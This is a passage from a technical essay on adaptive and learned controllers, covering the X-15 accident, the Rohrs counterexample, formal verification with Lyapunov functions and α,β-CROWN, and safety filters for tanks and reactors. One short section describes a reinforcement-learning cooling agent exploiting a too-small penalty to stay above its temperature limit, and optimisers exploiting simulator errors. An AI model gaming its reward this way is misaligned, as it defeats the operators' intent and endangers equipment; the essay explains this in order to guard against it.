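Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing experiment started the accident and that the loads from the MH-96's oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They also think the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. The oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. A related analysis, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), emphasises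 how the electrical, instrument and control failures together affected the pilot's decisions.

The adaptive controller was therefore one of several causes, but an important one, because the aircraft had already come out of its spin when the oscillation began. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96, and used later theory to design an adaptive controller with a proof of stability. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that this was still the only fatal accident to the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Few crewed vehicles have had such systems, so that record is weak evidence of how safe the systems are.

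### The Rohrs counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved several adaptive laws stable. The proofs assumed that engineers knew the number of stages of delay between a command and the plant's response. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed what could happen when that assumption was slightly wrong.

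In their example, the designer thinks the plant's output $y$ follows $\dot y = -y + 2u$. The controller is $u = k_r r + k_y y$, where $r$ is the setpoint, and it should make the plant behave like a faster reference model with output $y_m$. With $e = y - y_m$, the adaptive law adjusts the gains continuously:

$$\dot k_r = -r\,e, \qquad \dot k_y = -y\,e.$$

If the output is positive and too high, both gains fall, which lowers the output. For the assumed plant, the ideal gains are $k_r = 1.5$ and $k_y = -1$, and making $k_y$ more negative can never cause instability.

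The real plant in the example has an extra component that responds within a fraction of a second. An engineer could easily leave it out of the model, since it makes almost no difference to slow signals. But it limits the feedback gain. A standard stability calculation shows that the real plant becomes unstable once $k_y$ falls below about −17.

Rohrs and colleagues then held the setpoint at 2 and added a small ripple, $0.5\sin 8t$, to the output. In their simulation, the output seemed to settle, but $k_y$ kept drifting until the loop became unstable. The drift comes from the product of $y$ and $e$ in the adaptive law. The ripple appears in both, so the product contains the square of the ripple, which is never negative. For a ripple of amplitude $A$, this pushes $k_y$ down at an average rate of $A^2/2$. If the ripple kept its full size of 0.5, the rate would be 0.125 per second, and $k_y$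 would fall from its starting value of −0.65 to −17 in a little over two minutes.

A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance keeps the loop stable four times as long. A constant disturbance also eventually destabilised the loop. Filtering the plant's output did not help, and filtering the error only lowered the frequency at which an input could destabilise the loop.

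A setpoint that varied at 16.1 radians per second caused a different failure. At that frequency, the plant and its feedback loop respond half a cycle late, so corrections reinforce the error. The loop became unstable even though the gains were still at values that would have been safe if fixed. A slightly larger variation at 8 radians per second caused no instability.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing adaptive algorithms with confidence. The slow drift was a new kind of problem, which Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) distinguished from the instabilities of ordinary feedback. But the example doesn't rule out adaptive control in general. *Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples* stabilises the same plant with a later adaptive method. Anderson and Dehghani, in *Historical, generic and current challenges of adaptive control*,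 count the counterexample and bursting among the problems that engineers now understand and can mitigate, but regard some other difficulties of adaptive control as intrinsic. A stability proof still covers only the plant described in its assumptions, and no model describes a real plant completely.

### What the remedies cost

A dead zone stops the estimator from learning when the prediction error is small enough to be noise. In the reactor, a dead zone of 0.1 °C would have ignored the bad reading of 0.09 °C, so the gain would have stayed at 2. If the pump then did wear out, the prediction error would be 0.9 times the deviation, and learning would start only when the deviation passed 0.11 °C. The deviation would take about 18 minutes to grow that large from 0.02 °C, which is a small drawback.

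The drawback is greater when disturbances are large. To ignore the ripple in the Rohrs example, the dead zone would have to be wider than 0.5, a quarter of the setpoint, and the controller would then never learn to correct errors smaller than that. Engineers also have to know the size of the disturbances in advance, because the drift comes back if the dead zone is too narrow.

Projection keeps the estimate within a range that engineers consider possible. If they don't allow $\hat b$ to fall below 0.3, the gain can't exceed 3.3, and the worst factor with a healthy pump is −0.47, which is stable. But if wear cuts the true $b$ to 0.05, the estimate is stuck at 0.3 and the deviation grows by about 3% a minute. A limit of 0.24 would keep the loop stable with either pump, but with the worn one, 99% of each deviation would remain after a minute. Projection therefore works best when the plant's possible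 range is narrow, which is also when adaptation is least needed.

Deliberate excitation adds a test signal to the commands so that the estimator always has something to learn from. If the controller regularly moves $u$ up or down by 1, the reactor's temperature changes by 0.5 °C. With a sensor error of 0.09 °C, the estimated gain then stays between 0.41 and 0.59, and every gain in that range is safe. The drawback is that the reactor is never quite at its setpoint and the equipment wears faster.

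A smaller signal of 0.1 would disturb the product less, but it would move the temperature by only 0.05 °C. The sensor error could then put the estimate anywhere from −0.4 to 1.4, and a negative estimate would make the controller heat a reactor that was already too hot. Espana and Praly (1993) found that bursts can continue when the test signal is varied enough in principle but has too little energy. The signal must also avoid frequencies that excite the plant's unmodelled parts, as the Rohrs example shows.

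The X-15's engineers faced this last problem with the MH-96 controller, which relied on a small oscillation to set its gain. They added a deep filter to keep the controller from shaking the aircraft's structure at its natural frequency, but the filter delayed the control signals, which created new oscillations. They found an acceptable compromise only after lowering both the maximum and the minimum gain.

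Engineers can also limit how fast the controller may change. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) notes that a model identified under one controller is valid only for a restricted range of other controllers, so a change based on the model may itself cause instability. The jump from a gain of 2 to 20 is an extreme case. If the gain could rise by at most 10% a minute, it would take nine minutes to pass 4.4, where the healthy reactor becomes unstable, and a few larger movements during that time might correct the estimate. With a worn pump, however, the reactor would stay unstable until the gain reached 4, which would take eight minutes under the same limit.

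### What modern learning adds

Schoellig and colleagues point out that control engineers have long used data to deal with unknown plants, but that modern learning methods are harder to verify because of their scale and opacity. In the reactor, an engineer can display $\hat b$ and notice when it falls by 90% overnight. A neural network may have thousands of weights, none with a physical meaning that an engineer could check.

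A controller that learns from recent data can forget what it learned earlier, an old problem that neural networks make worse. Suppose the reactor's $b$ falls to 0.2 every summer. By autumn, the controller has a gain of 5. On the first cold day, $b$ returns to 0.5, the factor is −1.3 and the temperature diverges until the controller relearns. A network that also receives the outdoor temperature could in principle store a different response for each season, but training it only on summer data changes weights that its winter response also depends on. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

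The usual remedy is to keep old data and mix it into each round of training, much as Luo and colleagues did in their daily retraining, but doing so makes it harder to follow permanent changes. If half of the reactor's training data comes from before the pump wore out and half from after, with commands of similar size in both halves, least squares gives $\hat b = 0.275$. The resulting gain of 3.6 is too low for the worn pump, so the deviation grows by about 2% a minute.

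There is little field evidence on forgetting. In the 31-week building study, continued learning made almost no difference to cooling energy, so there was no sign of serious forgetting or of a clear benefit from relearning. A lack of excitation is easier to find in real plants, and it affected both the thermostat records from the Indiana house and Trane's old cooling records.

An RL agent that explores on live equipment applies deliberate excitation, often in a cruder form. Suppose an agent controls the reactor once a minute and picks a random command between −10 and 10 5% of the time. It will issue 72 random commands a day, each shifting the temperature by up to 5 °C. If one in 100 of them triggers an emergency shutdown, the plant will shut down about five times a week. Limiting the random commands to between −1 and 1 keeps each shift within 0.5 °C, but the agent then learns nothing about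 larger commands.

Lazic et al. and Luo et al. let their controllers explore on real cooling plants within such limits. Exploration is relatively safe there, though, because a building warms slowly and a bad command does little harm if the controller corrects it five minutes later.

A learning algorithm can also exploit an error in its reward. Suppose engineers reward a cooling agent with −1 point for every kilowatt it uses and −5 points for every degree above the temperature limit. If each extra degree saves 6 kW, the agent gains a net point for every degree above the limit, so it will learn to stay above it permanently. The training works as it should, but the penalty is too small. BMW's engineers avoided a subtler version of this problem by rewarding low measured power instead of low calculated losses.

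Errors in a simulator or a learned model cause similar trouble, because an optimiser tends to select the commands whose benefits the model overestimates. Suppose 100,000 settings all use the same energy, and the model's predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2%. The setting with the lowest prediction will appear to save almost 9%, although it saves nothing. Luo and colleagues' controller could search that many settings. Neighbouring settings share much of the same error, so the real effect would be smaller, but it helps to explain why the controller penalises uncertain predictions. An RL agent that trains for millions of steps in a simulator searches just as thoroughly.

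None of the companies running the industrial controllers described earlier has reported an agent exploiting its reward or simulator. Some may have caught this before deployment through simulator checks like those at Yokkaichi, but the engineers there have not published what they found.

Several learning controllers can also disturb one another. Suppose an engineer adds a second, equally strong pump to the reactor, with its own controller trained as if it were alone. Each controller uses a gain of 2, which would be ideal without the other. Together they give a factor of $1.2 - 1 - 1 = -0.8$, so the temperature swings back and forth for many minutes before it settles. With a third such controller, the factor is −1.8 and the temperature diverges.

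Letting the controllers learn together can fix this, because each then measures the combined effect and two of them settle at a gain of 1. But that gain suits each controller only while the other is running. If one pump stops, the factor rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and the remaining controller has to relearn. While several controllers are learning at once, every update to one changes the plant that the others are estimating.

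Such interference occurred on the X-15, although its controller adapted only its gains. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and each axis had its own adaptive gain. When large pitch commands used up all the surfaces' available movement, the aircraft lost roll control completely, and NASA reports that this happened again just after the spin on the last flight. At Fadhili, introducing the RL agents in phases made it easier to notice when a new agent upset the existing ones, but Aramco and Yokogawa have not published measurements of how the agents affect one another.

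## Can a learned controller be proved safe?

Engineers can prove that some learned controllers are safe, but so far mainly those that have stopped learning and that run plants with a known model and few state variables. A simulation checks one starting point, while a proof covers every state in a region. Engineers usually want to prove both stability and safety, where safety means only that the plant never breaks a limit. A controller can have either property without the other.

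### An energy that always falls

The reactor from the previous section, with a healthy pump, follows

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + 0.5\,u_k,$$

where $x$ is the temperature's deviation from the setpoint in °C. With the controller $u=-x$, the deviation shrinks to 0.7 of its size every minute, so the loop is obviously stable. A neural network on a more complicated plant offers no such simple factor, and nobody can simulate all of its trajectories.

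In the nineteenth century, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove stability without following trajectories. It uses a function $V$ that behaves like energy. $V$ is zero at the setpoint, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on software for such proofs, require it to fall by at least a fixed fraction $\kappa$:

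$$V(x_{k+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_k).$$

For the reactor, $V(x)=|x|$ works with $\kappa = 0.3$, so a deviation of 2 °C must fall below 0.06 °C within ten minutes. The condition involves only one step, so checking it doesn't require predicting the plant's state an hour ahead. However, it must hold at each of the infinitely many states in the region.

A stability proof often holds only near the setpoint. Suppose the controller can change the cooling water's temperature by at most 1 °C at a time. A deviation of 2 °C shrinks to $2.4-0.5=1.9$ °C, and the reactor recovers. If the deviation starts at 3 °C, it grows to $3.6-0.5=3.1$ °C and the reactor runs away. The plant returns to its setpoint from any deviation smaller than 2.5 °C, and these states form the region of attraction. Engineers usually certify a part of this region defined by $V(x)<\rho$. The plant can't leave that part because $V$ falls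 at every step there.

### Staying within a limit for good

A plant can satisfy a limit now and be certain to break it later. Suppose a car is 20 metres behind another one and closing at 15 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. If the car in front holds its speed, the car behind needs $15^2/(2\times5)=22.5$ metres to stop closing. The gap is still positive, so the car hasn't broken the limit, but no controller can prevent the crash. With a gap $d$, a closing speed $v$ and a maximum braking rate $a$, a collision is avoidable only if

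$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Proving safety therefore requires an invariant set $S$, which the controlled plant never leaves. It must contain all the starting states and none of the forbidden ones, and the controller $\pi$ must keep the plant inside:

$$x\in S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x,\pi(x))\in S.$$

Schoellig and colleagues distinguish this from control invariance, which requires only that some permitted command would keep the plant inside the set. The braking formula describes a control invariant set. A car in that set can stay safe, but it will still crash if its learned controller brakes too late.

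The reactor's controller could instead be a very small neural network, $u=-\text{ReLU}(x)$. ReLU, the most common building block of neural networks, returns the larger of its input and zero. This controller cools the reactor when it is too hot and does nothing when it is too cold. From any $x$ between 0 and 2, the next deviation is $0.7x$, between 0 and 1.4. The interval $[0,2]$ is therefore invariant, and a reactor that starts there never gets more than 2 °C too hot. But the loop isn't stable. If the reactor starts at $x=-0.01$, the command stays at zero, the deviation grows by 20% a minute, and after half an hour the reactor is more than 2 °C too cold.

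### Following every state at once

Engineers seldom know an invariant set for a realistic plant in advance, but they can search for one with reachability analysis. Starting from all possible initial states, they calculate a set that contains every state the plant could be in one step later, and repeat this for further steps. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the plant is safe for that many steps. If one set also lies entirely inside the set before it, the plant is safe for all time.

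The sets must include every state that the plant can reach. They may be larger than necessary, but this causes problems. Suppose the reactor with the ReLU controller starts in $[1,2]$, and engineers want to prove that $x$ never exceeds 2. The simplest method handles the plant and the controller separately. If $x$ is in $[1,2]$, then $1.2x$ is in $[1.2,2.4]$, the command $u$ is in $[-2,-1]$, and $0.5u$ is in $[-1,-0.5]$. Adding the intervals for $1.2x$ and $0.5u$ gives $[0.2,1.9]$.

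| Minute | Plant and controller treated as independent | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [0.2, 1.9] | [0.7, 1.4] |
| 2 | [−0.71, 2.18] | [0.49, 0.98] |
| 3 | [−1.94, 2.62] | [0.34, 0.69] |

After two minutes, the calculated range goes above 2, so the proof fails even though the real deviation never exceeds 1.4 after the first minute. The value 0.2 in the second row would require $x$ to be 1 in the plant's equation and 2 in the controller's at the same moment. The error then compounds, and by the second minute the range includes negative deviations that the reactor never reaches and the controller wouldn't correct.

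### Linear bounds and branching

The program α,β-CROWN, which the tutorial by Li and colleagues describes, avoids this error by keeping $x$ in the formula. Instead of giving each part of the system a range of numbers, it puts one straight line below the part's output and another above it. For a ReLU whose input lies between $\ell$ and $h$, there are three cases. If $\ell\ge0$, the output equals the input. If $h\le0$, the output is zero. If the range includes values on both sides of zero, then

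$$\alpha x \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{h}{h-\ell}\,(x-\ell),$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

On $[1,2]$ the ReLU's output is $x$, so the program can combine the two terms before it inserts any numbers. It gets $1.2x-0.5x=0.7x$, which has the true range $[0.7,1.4]$. The next step gives $[0.49,0.98]$, and the proof succeeds.

A deep network needs the same calculation at every layer. The program starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight in front of it. The result is a single linear function of the inputs that is never greater than the true output. Its minimum over a box is easy to find, because it is always at a corner. The whole pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training.

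The lines leave a gap when a ReLU's input can be positive or negative, and the program's tasks include choosing good slopes. If $x$ can be anywhere in $[-1,2]$, the upper bound on the next deviation is $(1.2-0.5\alpha)x$. Its largest value is 2.4 with $\alpha=0$ and 1.4, the true maximum, with $\alpha=1$.

Sometimes no choice of slope is enough to prove the condition. Take the stable controller $u=-x$ and try to prove that $V=|x|$ never rises on $[-2,2]$, which means that $|0.7x|-|x|\le0$. A network can represent $|x|$ as $\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$. Any line above $|0.7x|$ at both ends of the interval has a value of at least 1.4 in the middle, and any line below $|x|$ has a value of at most 0 there. The best provable upper bound on the difference is therefore 1.4, but the proof needs a bound of at most 0. If the program splits the interval at zero, which is called branching, the right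 half gives $0.7x-x=-0.3x$, which is never positive, and the left half works the same way. The program keeps splitting boxes until it has proved the condition on each one, found a state that violates it, or run out of time.

α,β-CROWN first searches for a violation, because one bad state settles the question. If it finds none, it tries to bound the whole region at once, and it branches only if that fails. It usually splits a box along the state variable that has the most influence on the bound, and it can process tens of thousands of boxes in parallel on a graphics processor.

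The program works on boxes, while the region of attraction usually has a curved boundary. Li and colleagues get round this by changing what it has to prove. For every $x$ in a box $B$ around the setpoint, it must show that

$$\big[\,V(x_{k+1})\le(1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ and }\ x_{k+1}\in B\,\big]\quad\text{or}\quad V(x)\ge\rho.$$

States with $V(x)\ge\rho$ pass automatically, so the controller may fail in the corners of the box without spoiling the proof for the region inside.

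At the setpoint, $V$ is zero and cannot fall further, so verifiers cannot confirm a strict decrease very close to it. They either allow a tiny tolerance or leave out a small region around the setpoint. If they leave out a region, the proof can show that the plant enters it and stays there, but not that the plant settles exactly at the setpoint.

### What current tools can manage

Deciding whether a loop with a neural-network controller is asymptotically stable is NP-hard even if the network has only one neuron, as Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*. This means that no known method is fast in every case. Particular controllers can still be easy to verify, so timings on actual examples are more informative than this general result.

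In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) published some of the clearest results. They trained a controller and a Lyapunov function for each of several simulated machines, then checked them with the verifier α,β-CROWN.

| Plant | State variables | What the verifier proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, path following and two others | 2 | Convergence to a small region around the setpoint | 3–4 seconds |
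| Cart-pole | 4 | The same | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 6 | Only that it never leaves a certain set | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Nothing | – |

On the plants with two state variables, an older solver called dReal took between two minutes and 11 hours, and on the cart-pole it returned no answer. Progress has been fast, but the times still rise steeply with the number of state variables. If a verifier had to cut each variable's range into ten slices, it would need 100 boxes for two variables, a million for six and a trillion for twelve. At that rate, a program ten times as fast could handle one more variable in the same time.

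The six-variable result is also limited, because it shows that the quadrotor stays inside the set but not that it ever settles. Li and colleagues checked only a thin shell around the set, where $V$ lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. The quadrotor would have to cross this shell to escape, and it can't because $V$ falls everywhere in it.

More than a million simulated flights of the twelve-variable quadrotor all converged, but a search still often found states where the Lyapunov condition failed. These states don't prove that the quadrotor would crash, because a poorly chosen $V$ can fail the condition even when the controller is good. The simulated flights are strong statistical evidence that the controller works from starting points drawn in the same way, but they don't rule out a small region where it fails.

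Network size also matters, particularly for methods that represent every ReLU exactly. Each ReLU whose input can have either sign can be on or off, so 50 of them have about $10^{15}$ combinations. A good solver rules out most of these without examining them one by one, but verified networks still tend to be small because there are so many combinations.

Researchers compare their programs every year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition that has a category for plants with neural-network controllers. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) found better results than the year before, with speed-ups of up to ten times. In 2026, four programs took part, on 12 benchmark problems.

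Most industrial controllers are beyond this range. The cooling controller in the DeepMind and Trane trial read 50 measurements and chose 12 commands. The safeguards the engineers published for Yokkaichi were simulator checks, alarms and interlocks, and did not include a proof of safety.

### Training a controller that can be verified

An ordinary trained controller usually fails verification, because training only improves its behaviour at the states it was trained on. Researchers therefore often train the controller and its Lyapunov function $V$ together. They search for states where $V$ doesn't fall, add these to the training data and train again. When they find no more such states, they run the verifier.

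In 2025, Li and colleagues tested this loop on the cart-pole. A first stage of training produced controllers that succeeded in every simulated run, but none passed formal verification. After the counterexample stage, all of them passed. Without the first stage, counterexample training never produced a working controller. Useful training states were also hard to find, because the cart-pole's region of attraction filled less than 1% of the training box and random samples almost always landed outside it. Li and colleagues instead chose one batch of states inside the current estimate of the region and another batch outside it.

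Their certified region for the cart-pole was more than 330 times as large as the best earlier one. They also report a gain of about 150,000 times for the six-variable quadrotor, but the verifier never certified that region. A search for counterexamples found none, which is weaker evidence than certification.

Another approach builds part of the proof into the network. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use

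$$V(x)=\tfrac12\,\lVert G(x)-G(0)\rVert^2,$$

where the network $G$ has a structure that always gives different outputs for different inputs. $V$ is then zero at the setpoint and positive everywhere else, whatever weights the training produces. The verifier only has to check that $V$ falls. Even so, training both networks from random weights often fails, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli first teach the controller to imitate a conventional linear one. They tested the method on a pendulum and a path-following task.

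Certified training goes further and trains the network to improve the verifier's own bound. The bound is a formula in the network's weights, so training can adjust the weights to tighten it. This pushes a controller that only narrowly satisfies the condition, or whose bounds are loose, towards one that is easier to verify. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, a quadrotor controller trained in this way took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

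### Repairing a controller that fails

If verification fails, blocking the command that leads directly to the forbidden state may come too late. In the car example, the mistake was failing to brake several seconds before the crash. Retraining can correct that mistake, but it changes the whole network and may introduce new failures.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that changes only the parts of a controller that need repair. It works on controllers that divide the state space into small cells and give one fixed command in each. It follows the reachable states forward until it finds a possible violation, then searches back one step at a time until it finds other commands that would avoid it. Two repairs may require different commands in the same cell, so a solver looks for a combination of commands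 that satisfies all the repairs.

They tried it on cruise control, where a car must not hit a slower one ahead. ReachECO repaired all five learned controllers and certified them for unlimited time from about 96% of the states in the test range where braking could still prevent a crash. Given only the definition of a crash and full braking as the alternative command, it took about 19 seconds and changed the command in about 13% of cells. When the researchers also specified the states where braking could no longer prevent a crash, it took 2 seconds. They also gave comparable networks 200,000 more steps of ordinary training, but all the resulting controllers still had failures in tests.

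In a second benchmark, a learned controller for a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification. The violation may have been a rare failure that the tests missed, or the verifier may have reported it only because its sets were too large. In either case, the controller could not have been proved safe without the repair.

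Kresse and colleagues used three test plants, all with few state variables, and consider scaling up to larger plants the most important remaining problem. Looking more steps ahead also quickly increases the computation required.

### The plant may differ from the model

All of these proofs apply to a mathematical model of the plant. The certified cruise controllers, for example, are proved safe behind a car that holds its speed, so the proof no longer applies if that car brakes.

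The reactor with the ReLU controller shows that such a proof can be correct and still dangerous to rely on. In the model, a reactor that starts in $[1,2]$ stays between 0 and 2 forever and approaches the setpoint at 0. In a real reactor, the slightest disturbance would eventually push the temperature below the setpoint, where the controller does nothing and the temperature runs away.

Engineers can deal with this by including the error in the proof. Let $w$ stand for everything the model leaves out, and suppose it never exceeds $W$ in size. With the controller $u=-x$,

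$$|x_{k+1}| \le 0.7\,|x_k| + W.$$

A reactor within 2 °C of its setpoint stays within that range if $1.4+W\le2$, so the proof tolerates disturbances of up to 0.6 °C a minute. In the long run, the deviation shrinks to at most $W/0.3$, which is 0.5 °C for $W=0.15$. The effect of the starting point fades and the remaining deviation depends on the size of the disturbance, a property Schoellig and colleagues call input-to-state stability. The ReLU controller fails this test for any $W$ above zero, so attempting a robust proof would have exposed the problem.

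The same margin can cover wear. If the pump's effect $b$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the model's prediction is wrong by at most $0.3\times2=0.6$ °C, which is just within the margin if there are no other disturbances. With the badly worn pump from the previous section, $b$ is 0.05 and the error can reach 0.9 °C. The proof no longer holds, and the deviation grows by 15% a minute.

The proof is only as trustworthy as $W$, which comes from outside it. Learned models can supply error bounds, but only under assumptions about the plant. For a neural-network model, engineers typically have to assume a limit on how quickly the true dynamics can change from one state to another. Data from a healthy pump can't show how the plant will behave once the pump is worn. Engineers can choose a larger $W$ to be safe, but the proof for the reactor's 2 °C limit already fails when $W$ is 0.7 °C.

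Robust proofs are therefore most convincing for machines with well-understood physics and measured tolerances, such as electric motors, and less convincing for a column whose feed composition changes every day.

### Cameras have no adequate specification

A limit on temperature is easy to write as a formula. For a driving network, engineers would like to prove properties such as "whenever there is a stopped lorry ahead, the network detects it". But nobody has a formula that describes all images of a stopped lorry, in every kind of weather, from every angle and with every load. A verifier can show that a network's output barely changes if each pixel changes by 1%, but fog and glare change pixels by much more.

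Researchers can avoid analysing the camera images by assuming a limit on the error in the network's estimates. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) studies an aircraft that taxis along a runway's centreline, with a network that estimates its position and heading from the images of a wing-mounted camera. The paper treats each estimate as the true state plus an error $e$ within that limit, and looks for the worst possible sequence of errors.

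In the reactor example, the controller acts on $x+e$ instead of $x$, so its command is $-(x+e)$ and the next deviation is $0.7x-0.5e$. The deviation stays within the 2 °C limit as long as $e$ never exceeds 1.2 °C.

The method works backwards from the forbidden states to find every starting point from which the worst errors could cause a failure. It can give tighter answers than following boxes forward, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, of which the taxiing aircraft has only three.

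Lin and colleagues argue that assuming a limited error loses no generality, since the limit can always be large enough to include every error that occurs in service. That is mathematically true, but engineers have to choose the limit before they have seen those errors. The assumption is reasonable for a camera that measures the distance to a painted line and is sometimes off by 20 centimetres. It doesn't help much with a network that misses a vehicle completely, as happened in some of the crashes that NHTSA is investigating. No realistic limit on position error covers a vehicle that is missing from the list of objects. Lin and colleagues leave more general models of how images arise to future work.

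### Every update needs a new proof

A proof applies to one set of weights. If engineers retrain the network, even slightly, $V$ may stop falling somewhere, and they have to run the verifier again. Verification takes seconds for a plant with two state variables, so they could repeat it after every update. For the six-variable quadrotor, it took 58 hours. A controller retrained every night, like the one in the DeepMind and Trane trial, would change twice in that time.

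ReachECO saves some of this work during a repair by resuming its analysis at the earliest step the change affects. This helps when the repair alters 39 cells. Ordinary retraining can change the commands everywhere, so the analysis would have to start over.

A proof can also cover a range of controllers in advance. With a healthy pump and any gain between 1 and 3, the reactor's factor lies between 0.7 and −0.3, so $|x|$ falls by at least 30% each minute, even if an adaptive controller changes its gain every minute. An engineer could let the controller learn within this range without running the verifier again. For the badly worn pump, however, a gain of 3 gives a factor of 1.05, so the controller would have to be allowed a higher gain. A neural network with thousands of weights rarely has such a simple safe range.

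The plant can also change without any software update to prompt a new proof. Engineers can watch for this by comparing each measurement with the model's prediction. Suppose the proof for $u=-x$ assumes errors of at most 0.2 °C, and the pump's effect suddenly drops to 0.05. The prediction is then wrong by 0.45 times the deviation, so the error exceeds 0.2 °C only once the reactor is more than about 0.44 °C from its setpoint. The deviation then takes about 11 minutes to reach 2 °C.

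## What protects the machine when the learned controller is wrong?

The 11 minutes between the first large prediction error and the reactor reaching its limit help only if something can take over from the learned controller. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, points out that an alarm cannot prevent an unsafe action unless some component has the authority to intervene. Engineers therefore put several protective layers around a controller.

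For example, a learned controller might fill a tank before each batch, choosing the inflow once a minute. The level must stay below 2.0 m, and the tank overflows at 2.4 m.

| Layer, from the controller outwards | What it might do for the tank |
|---|---|
| Limits on commands | Allow at most 4 units of inflow, whatever the level |
| Safety filter | Cut any inflow that would bring the level too close to 2.0 m |
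| Switch to a simple controller | Take the valve away from the learned controller above 2.0 m |
| Operator | Close the valve by hand after an alarm at 2.1 m |
| Independent shutdown system | Close a second valve when a separate float reaches 2.2 m |

Fixed limits on commands need no model of the plant. In the Indiana house heating trial, Mulayim and colleagues blocked every thermostat setpoint below 17 °C for both MPC and RL. That limit didn't depend on the RL controller's faulty estimate of solar heating.

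Fixed limits also don't change with the state of the plant. An inflow of 3 units is harmless when the level is 1.2 m but breaks the tank's limit when the level is 1.8 m, so a fixed cap on inflow would have to be zero to be safe at every level.

### Three kinds of filter

A safety filter takes the state into account. One common type uses a barrier function, which measures how far the plant is from its limit. For a level of $L$ metres, the tank's margin is $h = 2.0 - L$. If the filter checked only that the next level was below 2.0 m, the controller could use up the whole margin in one step. A barrier filter instead limits how fast the margin may shrink, for example by at most half per step:

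$$h_{k+1} \ge \tfrac12 h_k.$$

The designer's model is that each unit of inflow $u$ adds 0.1 m, so the rule becomes

$$0.1\,u_k \le \tfrac12(2.0 - L_k), \quad\text{or}\quad u_k \le 5\,(2.0-L_k).$$

At 1.8 m, the filter reduces a proposed inflow from 3 units to 1, and the level rises to 1.9 m. It allows 0.5 units in the next minute and 0.25 in the minute after that, so the level approaches 2.0 m without reaching it. At 1.2 m it would allow up to 4 units, so a proposal of 3 would pass unchanged. In the general form that Schoellig and colleagues give, the permitted loss can be any suitable function of the margin, and the filter picks the permitted command closest to the proposed one.

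Suppose someone fits a stronger pump, so that a unit of inflow actually adds 0.25 m. The filter still allows 1 unit at 1.8 m, and the level reaches 2.05 m. The filter's protection depends on how accurate its model is, although the halving rule absorbs some error. The level can reach 2.0 m in one step only if a unit adds at least 0.2 m, twice the modelled amount.

Engineers could design the filter for 0.25 m per unit from the start, but it would then allow only 0.4 units at 1.8 m. If a unit really added 0.1 m, filling the tank from 1.8 to 1.99 m would take 14 minutes instead of 5. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) argue that industrial users need certified limits, a predictable computing time and an easily understood setting for how early a filter intervenes.

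The halving rule can also require a change the valve cannot make. Suppose the valve opens at once but can close by only one unit a minute. At 1.2 m, an inflow of 4 units satisfies the rule, and the level rises to 1.6 m. The rule now allows at most 2 units, but the valve can only close to 3 in the next minute and 2 in the minute after, so the level rises to 1.9 m and then 2.1 m. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of conflict, which can leave a filter with no permitted command. For linear plants, it derives ways to check in advance whether the conflict can occur.

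A predictive safety filter avoids the problem by finding a way out before it accepts a command. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have the filter search for a whole sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the proposed command $u_{\text{prop}}$ and ends in a set of states $\mathcal S$ already known to be safe:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - u_{\text{prop}}\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\; x_i\in\mathcal X,\; u_i\in\mathcal U,\; x_N\in\mathcal S.$$

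For the tank, $\mathcal S$ contains every level below 2.0 m with the valve closed. Suppose the level is 1.2 m and the controller proposes 4 units. Even if the valve then closes as fast as possible, $4+3+2+1=10$ units flow in and the level reaches 2.2 m. Starting with 3.5 units would let in 8 and bring the level to 2.0 m, so the filter cuts the command to just under 3.5. If the filter cannot find a new plan a minute later, it follows the rest of the old one, which still ends with the valve closed.

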